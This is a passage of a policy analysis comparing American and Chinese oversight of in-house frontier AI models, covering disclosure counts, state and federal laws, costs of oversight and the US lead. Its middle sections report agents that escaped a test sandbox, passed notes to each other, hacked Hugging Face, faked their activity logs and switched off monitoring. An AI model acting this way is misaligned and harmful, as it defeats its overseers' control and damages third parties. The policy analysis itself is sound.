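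The most widely quoted evidence on disclosure in practice is a count by SemiAnalysis, a California research firm. It covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. The researchers looked for published safety results that they could match to each specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the findings from a Reuters report.

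| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 releases with some kind of safety disclosure but no result that the researchers could match. Of the 31 matched results, 22 appeared only after launch, too late to inform a decision to use the model. By then, an open-weight developer also could not withdraw its model.

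The percentage probably makes the companies look more secretive than they are about their most important models. SemiAnalysis counted every release equally, and Chinese developers often release one model in several sizes and versions. A company might release a model in eight sizes, each with a basic and a chat version, and publish a thorough report on only the largest chat version. It would then have disclosed results for one release in 16, or about 6%, even though it had tested the version most likely to be dangerous. A count limited to each company's strongest model of the year would be more informative. The period also begins in 2021, before it was common anywhere to publish such tests, so any recent improvement is hard to see in the total.

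SemiAnalysis also could not count private tests, and there must be many. The tests for filing are private, for example, so the 813 releases with no disclosure include models that their makers and the government checked for banned content. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly also tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

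So the count is good evidence that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, but weak evidence that they rarely test. It is even weaker evidence about in-house use, because every model in the sample was released. A company that publishes no safety results for a model it sells is unlikely to publish them for one it keeps to itself, but the count cannot confirm that.

### Tests by other Chinese and foreign institutions

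CAICT, the think tank behind the December 2024 commitments, regularly tests Chinese models. Its July 2025 evaluation of code generation covered two DeepSeek models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu. Besides the two high-risk ratings mentioned earlier, CAICT rated nine models medium, three low and one "controllable", the safest rating. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, most of the reported results are anonymous, so a reader cannot tell which company's model was dangerous.

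ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that CAICT also doesn't publicly link scores to companies in its general safety benchmark. CAICT published new results every quarter, and the update for the last quarter of 2024 covered 16 models and several methods of attack. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also removes the commercial pressure that a bad published score would create, and leaves CAICT and the companies as the only ones who can act on the results.

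Foreign testers name the Chinese models they evaluate. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox, a closed environment for testing AI, according to The Straits Times. Outsiders can run such tests on a Chinese model only after its developer has released it.

Some Chinese companies changed their practice in the second half of 2026. Concordia AI's briefings from September and October describe a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and measures by Moonshot to limit what Kimi will do in cyberattacks. A staged release could give a developer more time to correct a model before full release, though it also gives the developer's own staff a longer head start with it.

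### American and Chinese practice compared

SemiAnalysis's figures cover only Chinese companies, so they do not measure how far those companies are behind American ones. Google and Meta have also released many small variants of their open models, and a good share of all their releases probably have no specific result. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish safety tests with their most capable models, and California's SB 53 now requires a transparency report at release. China has no equivalent requirement.

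The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) applied the same criteria to developers from both countries, using evidence up to 8 November 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.AI, DeepSeek and the American companies Meta and xAI received a D, and Alibaba's cloud business a D−. The American companies differed from each other about as much as the leading ones differed from the Chinese companies. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and the grades rest on experts' judgement, so the exact marks matter less than the order. The report concluded that even the highest-graded companies lacked independent oversight.

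Disclosure to governments was also patchy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported a written rule to notify a regulator about incidents, while two others reported no policy on telling outside bodies about them.

US developers have a thin record on in-house models, but a better one than Chinese developers. In October 2025 Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that one of its models might sabotage work, including work inside the company, and METR reviewed it. METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring of its in-house agents. No Chinese developer is known to have allowed either kind of outside check. Promises and reviews do not always prevent accidents. OpenAI's framework had covered important in-house agents for more than a year before its agents carried out a break-in in July 2026.

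Chinese companies have begun to discuss how to verify safety commitments. In November 2026, staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which recommends shared verification so that anyone can check, compare and track companies' commitments over time. For the most serious risks, it also recommends setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the option of shutting a system down. These safeguards would come before deployment, but the conference's summary does not specify whether deployment includes a company's own use. The report represents only its writing group's views, so it does not commit the companies to any of these measures.

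## One internal model under two sets of rules

Suppose that a developer in San Francisco and another in Hangzhou each train a model with more than 10^26 operations. For six months, only the developer's own staff use each model, to write code and run experiments. Each developer then finds that its agents have broken into the servers of a software firm in its own country and copied private data. The break-in injures nobody and costs the firm $2 million. A month later, both developers release their models to the public. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026, and that case gives some idea of how the American rules work in practice.

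### Assumptions and results

Each company had revenue of $3 billion last year. Over the past 36 months, each had revenue of $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development. The San Francisco company is therefore a large developer under California's SB 53, which applies that label to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be in the top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The Chinese rules have no size thresholds. The Hangzhou company sells only in mainland China, so American law does not apply to it.

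The table applies the rules in force in early December 2026 to the whole story, so it leaves out New York's and Illinois's laws. The middle column uses the FRONTIER Act's July text and assumes the Commerce Department has already written its rules and licensed assessors. A question mark means the legal text leaves the answer open.

| | San Francisco, rules in force | San Francisco, FRONTIER Act | Hangzhou, rules in force |
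|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | Safety framework already public; no duty to tell anyone about the model | Framework meets federal minimum; company registered; licensed assessor has access | Approval from the company's ethics committee, and from outside experts (?) |
| Start of in-house use | Review safeguards if use is "extensive" (?); send the state a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | Review safeguards however light the use; summaries to Commerce, normally every three months; assessor reports at least every six | No filing; back to the ethics committee if the project's risks change (?) |
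| Break-in | Report to the state within 15 days, but only if the agents deceived the company (?) | Report to Commerce within 72 hours as loss of control (?) | Back to the ethics committee; report to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours (?) |
| Release | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report; assessment continues | File with the cyberspace office and pass its tests first |
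| Who can stop in-house use | Nobody under SB 53; a court, if the Attorney General sues under another law (?) | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent (?) | Ethics committee; in practice, any powerful authority that hears of the danger |
| Who can stop release | Nobody under SB 53; Commerce, through export controls (?) | Commerce Secretary, on the same condition | Provincial cyberspace office |
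| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaking an order | Suspension of an unfiled service; for other breaches, penalties in other laws (?) |

### Six months of in-house use

The San Francisco company has no new legal duties when training ends. It has needed a framework since training began, and it doesn't have to tell any official that the model exists. The first document the state receives about the model is likely to be a summary of the risks of using it in-house. If the company reports every three months, it would submit two summaries before the break-in through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center portal, which the state's Office of Emergency Services runs for these reports. The summaries would cover only the assessments the company had chosen to make, so they might not mention what its agents can reach on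 the internet.

The Hangzhou company needs more permission. Its ethics committee should have approved the project before training began, after considering whether people could intervene in the system. Outside experts should probably have reviewed it too, because the rules require this for models able to influence public opinion. The company could argue that a coding tool for its own engineers has no such influence. Even with both approvals, a decision from the previous year would provide little information about what engineers have since connected the agents to.

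The FRONTIER Act gives someone outside the company the best chance of noticing trouble early. A licensed assessor could ask for records at any time, and so might find in the second month that hundreds of agents shared one password. The assessor could recommend a fix, and the company would have 14 days to respond.

### The break-in and the release

The break-in injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe, so California requires a report only if the agents deceived the company to get around its controls or monitoring. If they only used stolen passwords, the San Francisco company has nothing to report. If they also falsified the logs that its monitoring system reads, the company may have to report, but only if the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the company is the first to judge.

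*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the flaw in this test. Incident reports are meant to help officials judge how dangerous an event was, but the law requires a report only after someone has established the danger. The paper proposes requiring a brief report on any unexpected behaviour that suggests a serious failure, and keeping longer reports for the worst cases. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so adding their laws would shorten the deadline to 72 hours but would not make it any clearer that the break-in must be reported.

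Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control counts even if it causes no injury. Missing the 72-hour deadline by a week could cost the company $7 million. An order to stop using the model is much less likely, because the Secretary would have to find that a $2 million theft was a sign of an impending disaster on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The four-hour deadline in the Hangzhou column comes from China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025 and are not specific to AI. Most network operators must report a serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. The rules clearly cover the firm that suffered the break-in, but they may not cover the developer, since the damage happened on someone else's network. The developer would have a weaker case for not reporting if the agents had also compromised its own servers. If the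 rules do apply to it, the Chinese developer must report far sooner than the American one. But the officials who received the report would be looking for a network intrusion, and nothing would require them to ask whether the developer could still control its agents. If the victim were a firm in Singapore, the four-hour rule would probably not apply.

Only the Hangzhou company has to pass the cyberspace office's tests before it can release its model. The break-in would not count against it in those tests, which are about content. The San Francisco company can release its model once it has published a transparency report, which must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. In a real dispute over such documents, reported in September by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI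 of releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it ran mainly on a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never planned to release. Rules that start at release, such as China's filing procedure, would never have applied to this model. SB 53's clause on "extensive" internal use might not have applied either.

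According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with its usual filters against cyberattacks switched off. The agents worked in a sandbox that could reach only one internal server, which supplied software packages. From May they used that server to leave notes for one another. In July they found a previously unknown flaw in it and got onto the internet. Guessing that Hugging Face might store the test's answers, they collected passwords that its users had exposed online and found weaknesses in its systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

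OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. None of them was running in the test.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents. On 20 July they found, and told Hugging Face, that passwords in the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, ten days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

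That was faster than the 15 days California's law would have allowed if it had applied. But OpenAI had seen earlier warnings, and a legal deadline would have depended on which of them counted as discovery. The table assumes that the law covered each event.

| What OpenAI's staff had found | Date | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leaving notes and reaching the internet without permission | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
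| Suspicious network activity, traced to ExploitGym; staff let the test continue | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents with administrator control of the package server | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

If an agent reaching the internet without permission counts as loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required three reports before the intrusion began, and the earliest would have given officials six weeks' notice. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the bill that way, and points out that no networked test environment is fully secure, so such reports could be frequent. They would be more useful if someone at the Commerce Department could identify the serious ones. In June, even OpenAI's own responders saw the agents using the package server to move through the network and advised that the test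 need not stop.

OpenAI itself blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". The race objection includes only the time developers lose to oversight, but they lose time to accidents too, and a rule that prevented an accident might save more time than it took.

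### The official response

Unnamed sources told Reuters that the FBI heard about the incident before OpenAI understood what had happened, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI later told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. No frontier AI law is known to have required this contact.

Congress reacted within days. On 23 July House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). A week later the House Homeland Security Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing and complained that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. Altman was in Washington that week to press for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model. In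 June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but no federal agency publicly ordered OpenAI to stop anything, even after an actual break-in.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's frontier AI law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, described only the incident categories that involve harm and left out deception, the one that might have applied.

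Snow spoke before the fullest evidence was available. In late August an independent review by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case that they deceived their developer. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not help OpenAI, since ExploitGym measured hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the test as covered. The harder question is still whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the state has not publicly revised its answer.

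OpenAI also limited the review to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. The reviewers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. An auditor under Illinois's law would not have to accept such terms, because the developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs.

OpenAI asked California on 24 August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, also recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

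The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, instead relied on unfair competition and public nuisance claims, which are much older than any AI law. He announced an investigation in September, sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, almost four months after the company's disclosure. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had published only 27.

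Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, along with $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting every misled customer instead would produce a far larger sum. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

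The complaint also covers ordinary in-house use. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. This behavior is closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face break-in was. However, reports under the law are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

### No public Chinese case

By early December 2026, no Chinese developer or regulator had publicly described in-house agents breaking into another organisation. The closest case is the sandbox escape by Moonshot's Kimi K3, which British government testers found after the model's release.

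For American companies, a lack of disclosed failures turned out to be weak evidence that none had occurred. In July KQED reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers had disclosed no such failures, and warned that this did not show they had had none. Within weeks Meta had disclosed some. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only because it reviewed old tests after OpenAI's announcement.

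Suppose there is a 50% chance that a given Chinese lab has had one such incident, and that incidents there become public about one time in three, as OpenAI's did according to the complaint. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate to 40%. The disclosure rate in China could well be lower, because Chinese labs rarely publish safety results, no known rule would make them announce such an incident, and managers may fear the official reaction. But an intrusion as large as the one at Hugging Face would be harder to hide than a small one.

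A victim might not expose the lab either. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but the link to OpenAI emerged only when OpenAI compared the stolen passwords with Hugging Face's records. If the agents had belonged to a lab that kept its findings to itself, the source of the attack might still be unknown.

Chinese labs may also have had fewer incidents. They have less computing power, and few companies could run about 700 agents at once on a single test, the number that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A lab that tests its models less for hacking also gives them fewer chances to break out, though it learns less about what they can do.

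## Whether the objection holds if Chinese developers are less constrained

If oversight does not delay Chinese developers, *c* is zero and the West's remaining lead is *L* − *d*. The race objection then depends on how long oversight would delay Western developers (*d*), how long their lead is (*L*), and whether a shorter lead is worse than the accidents oversight might prevent.

### What oversight costs in money

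Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay estimates the cost of testing from the budgets of two non-profit testers, METR (about $5 million a year) and Apollo Research ($15 million). He allows $25 million for a big company to do the same work at its own salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that complexity, personnel and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs overall. He adds another 1% for possible future requirements, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips. At 2%, the total is $500 million to $1.5 billion per model.

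These are small sums for the largest companies. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on capital projects this year. Even $1.5 billion is about 0.2% of that. The cost would matter more to a smaller developer. The FRONTIER Act's second tier starts at $1 billion of AI spending over three years, and $25 million a year would be 7.5% of that amount, though a company of that size would presumably buy fewer tests.

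METR's recent examination at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work, or about $500,000 even if each person cost $1 million a year.

Alexander also offers a way to convert costs into time, by equating a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If rules add 2% to costs, a company that could train a model ten times the size of China's best can train one 9.8 times the size. On his scale, that shortens its lead by three to six days. He allows that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that several such rules might add up. A 10% increase in costs would shorten the lead by two to four weeks, and a doubling by four to seven months, which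 could matter in a close race.

### What a delay to in-house use costs

Alexander's method treats oversight as an added cost of training. It leaves out the possibility that a rule keeps a company's researchers from using their best tool, and the evidence that this would set the company back significantly has become much stronger since he wrote.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is a combined benchmark score that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training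 compute does not explain it.

Some of this evidence comes from in-house models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as one jump followed by normal progress, but that the unreleased models make this reading untenable.

Researchers must work much more than twice as fast to double a company's overall progress, according to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress also comes from bigger training runs, so doubling it would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to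 find as a company uses them up, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more computing power for experiments, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. He models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In that model, AI would have to multiply researchers' output by about 3.5 to double progress by itself, but only by 2 if research compute also doubled.

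These figures allow a rough estimate of the burden of each kind of oversight. The estimate sets the old pace at 1 and the current pace at 2, with AI supplying 0.8 of the increase. It assumes that staff who cannot use the newest model fall back on the previous one, which gives them half of AI's benefit. Their pace then drops to 1.6, so they lose a fifth of a day's progress for each day without the new model. The table also assumes that an employee costs $500,000 a year and that the company spends $25 billion a year on computing.

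| Measure | Money | Progress lost, in days at the current pace |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of in-house risk every three months | $5 million a year for ten staff | None directly |
| Resident outside assessors | $25 million a year for 50 staff | None directly |
| Two-week test before staff may use a new model | $25 million a year | 3 per model |
| 45-day suspension of the newest model | Small | 9 |
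| 45-day suspension of all development | Up to $3 billion in idle chips | 45 |
| 45-day delay to release only | Lost sales | None directly |

A company that tested two new models a year and had a one in ten chance each year of the worst suspension would lose about ten days a year on average. If Tadepalli is right, it would lose little more than half that time to the test and the narrower suspension.

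The estimate supports one part of the objection. Delaying a model's in-house use slows researchers, whereas delaying only its release still lets them use their best model. A full halt loses twice as much progress as it would have at the old pace. Cotra adds that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, 45 days could be decisive. METR is more cautious about current AI, reporting that it cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

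The table omits Krishnan's coordination friction, the slowdown that comes from more people having to agree. If friction made a lab 10% slower, the lab would lose 36 days a year, more than three times the total above. No one has measured this for AI oversight. Anthropic's progress doubled during a period when California's SB 53 was mostly in force, but this is weak evidence against a large slowdown because SB 53 requires little that could slow a lab. The objection to reporting and audits therefore depends almost entirely on a slowdown that its advocates assert but have not estimated. The objections to halts and to the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth have better support.

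### How large the American lead is

Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026), a New York Times report from 23 September. In April, Chan put the lead at "several months or more". By 27 November the lead may have been growing. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

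By contrast, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported on 9 October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. Both claims can be true, because a percentage gap on benchmarks is a poor measure of how many months behind a developer is. A model that scores 93 out of 100 makes nearly twice as many mistakes as one that scores 96, and its developer might need many months to catch up.

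These figures all compare models that outsiders can test. The lead that matters most for in-house use is between the models each side's researchers are using now, and nobody outside the labs can measure it. METR's finding suggests that this lead may be growing. If American labs had a six-month lead and then progressed at twice the old pace for a year while Chinese labs stayed at the old pace, the lead would grow to 18 months of work at the old pace. A day's delay for oversight would then set American labs back further, but they would have a larger lead. This assumes that Chinese labs do not speed up in the same way, though they can already use American models to help with their research.

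Most of the US lead comes from computing power. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chan says the bottleneck is manufacturing. China's chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so they make leading-edge chips on older equipment, and many of those chips are defective.

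Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones in several ways that have little to do with American oversight. Anthropic lists smuggled chips, distillation, and computing power rented in Southeast Asia. Export rules don't cover the rentals because they control chip sales, not remote access. The House voted 369 to 22 in January to close that gap, but the Senate had not acted by May. Chan adds that Chinese labs have also made innovations in efficiency, and that distillation does not fully explain their success.

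Chip policy affects the US lead far more than oversight does. Alexander quotes projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, about 10 times with it, and about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. On his scale, a fall from 10 times to twice would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months, about 80 times the effect of a 2% rise in training costs. He notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, supported those sales. Washington has since tightened limits on chip exports at least once, shortly before the November summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

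The US advantage in chips may not last. Chinese-made chips took 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, up from at most a tenth before 2023, and Chan expects export controls to slow China now but speed up its chip industry later. Alexander thinks China will probably solve its chip shortage in the 2030s, and that the race objection might then deserve more weight.

### China's progress under its own rules

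The objection has already changed American policy. In May President Trump cancelled an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed in June cut the period for government testing from ninety days to thirty.

In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) replies that China largely caught up during four years in which it had the world's most burdensome AI regulations. The filing rules hurt at first, as some companies waited several months for approval and others gave up on generative AI for industrial applications. China's best models were far behind when the rules took effect in 2023, but within two years DeepSeek was competing with American labs.

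Sheehan credits capital, research talent and computing power for this, and does not claim that regulation caused it. He thinks the same factors have since helped American companies regain some of their advantage. He also credits the way China regulated, with narrow rules that officials revised often. Regulators who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with companies, and enforcement became quicker and more reasonable.

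His argument is good evidence against the claim that a country cannot regulate AI and still compete. It is much weaker evidence about in-house models, because China's filing rules exempt them and so delayed products more than research. China has no precedent for the American proposals that would delay in-house use.

There are other reasons for caution. Rules might slow a leader more than a follower, because a follower can copy while the leader has to find its own way. China might also have caught up sooner without the rules. And its officials were trying to limit the economic harm. For example, they softened the 2023 rules after companies objected. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the planning commission later promoted reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy. If officials soften rules whenever they threaten growth, the rules will rarely hurt it.

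### Whether a shorter lead is worse than weaker oversight

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that giving up safety oversight to win the AI race is a bad trade even on national security grounds. Abiri calls the belief that nations must do this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three false promises.

Abiri disputes three promised benefits of deregulation. The first is a lasting lead. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would permanently give up safety for an advantage that disappears within months. The second is faster innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is security. In his view, deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads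 the ability to make biological weapons after that, and eventually leads countries to deploy systems they can't control.

Anthropic's paper argues for a lead over China on the grounds that whoever builds the most capable AI will shape the rules for it, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use it for repression, cyberattacks and military power. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Party would have had first access to a system that can find and combine software flaws by itself. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and thinks this is possible if Washington closes the loopholes on chips and distillation.

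Abiri and Anthropic disagree most about whether a lead can last. Abiri treats the spread of AI capabilities as inherent to software, while Anthropic treats it as a failure of policy. Anthropic also argues that a lead in computing power compounds, because a lab with more computing power finds better algorithms sooner. METR's results give Anthropic's view more support than it had when Abiri wrote. Abiri's figures also come from benchmarks, which have the weakness already described, and capabilities spread largely through products that rivals can study. The capabilities of a model kept inside the company spread more slowly, unless someone steals the model.

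Abiri's second point is his weakest. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, and one of the reviews finds that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That suggests regulation often does little harm, but not that it helps, and the finding may not apply to a lab where a month's delay is a bigger setback each year.

Anthropic's argument supports the race objection less than it appears to. Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and more exports of American AI, none of which involves lighter oversight of American developers. It also says that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate, while a long lead would give democracies "critical breathing room". If the purpose of a lead is to allow time for caution, using none of that time for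 caution defeats the purpose. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs it wants to restrict, so its proposals serve its business as well as its stated aims.

The fourth premise depends on a comparison that nobody can make precisely. Suppose oversight raises the chance of losing the lead by two percentage points and lowers the chance of an in-house catastrophe by one. Oversight is then worth having if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as losing the lead. Someone who shares Abiri's view would value the lead little, expecting it to vanish anyway. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would value it very highly, but would also have to raise their estimate of what could go wrong inside the lab.

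The objection also depends on China's goals. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence and care more about using AI in factories, health care and government. Alexander describes the same strategy and concludes that America should worry more about rules that burden schools, hospitals and small businesses than about rules for a few labs. If they are right, oversight of in-house models affects the part of the race that Beijing is least focused on. But Beijing may change its goals quickly if AI that improves itself turns out to matter most.

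### Theft of unreleased models

Oversight may slow American labs, but it may also protect their lead. A competitor that stole the weights of an American lab's best in-house model could gain in a day capabilities that would otherwise take it six months to develop. Alexander calls SB 53, which includes a clause on unreleased weights, the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation. He also notes that measures to stop a hostile AI from hacking its way out of a data centre help keep spies out.

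If such rules cut the annual chance of a theft by six percentage points, they would save an average of about 11 days of a six-month lead each year, slightly more than the ten days estimated above for oversight. This estimate overstates the benefit, since a thief would still need chips to run the model and would not get the know-how to build the next one. SB 53's effect on security is also uncertain, because the law lets each company set its own standard.

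Oversight also creates targets for espionage, as an assessor with unredacted records from several labs would be. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could accelerate other developers. Illinois's rule that auditors may have to work on site without taking notes addresses the same concern.

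Unlike theft, distillation requires access to the model, because the rival copies its answers. A rule that delayed release would therefore also delay copying. Competitors can't query a model that is used only in-house, so delaying that use would slow the lab without hiding anything more from them. Testing before release would reduce the US lead over China less than testing before in-house use, but it would come too late to catch a model that is dangerous inside the lab.

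Alexander also argues that governments overreact after accidents, so modest rules now could prevent larger ones later. He wrote that before the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted a shutdown bill in the House within days.

### The talks of September and November 2026

The asymmetry could shrink if both countries agreed to oversee their labs. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, and the White House said afterwards that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) described the summit as short on breakthroughs and noted that Beijing did not immediately comment. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November.

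Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the time of a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders, and agreed that "minimum guardrails" were needed. Trump also said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

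China prefers to say that AI should stay "under human control". Xi used the phrase at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). China's account of the Shenzhen meeting used "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Unlike the agreement on military decisions, the phrase is broad enough to cover an in-house model. But neither government has defined control, named anyone to check it or accepted a duty towards the other. China's domestic guidance has a similar gap, as it describes loss of control in detail but makes nobody responsible for detecting it.

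Anthropic expects talks to go best when the United States is far ahead, because Washington would then have more to offer or withhold. But a large lead could also make talks harder, because a country that is far behind may see any limit as a way to keep it behind. The tighter chip controls before the Shenzhen meeting would have done little to persuade Beijing otherwise.

### Why in-house use is hard to verify

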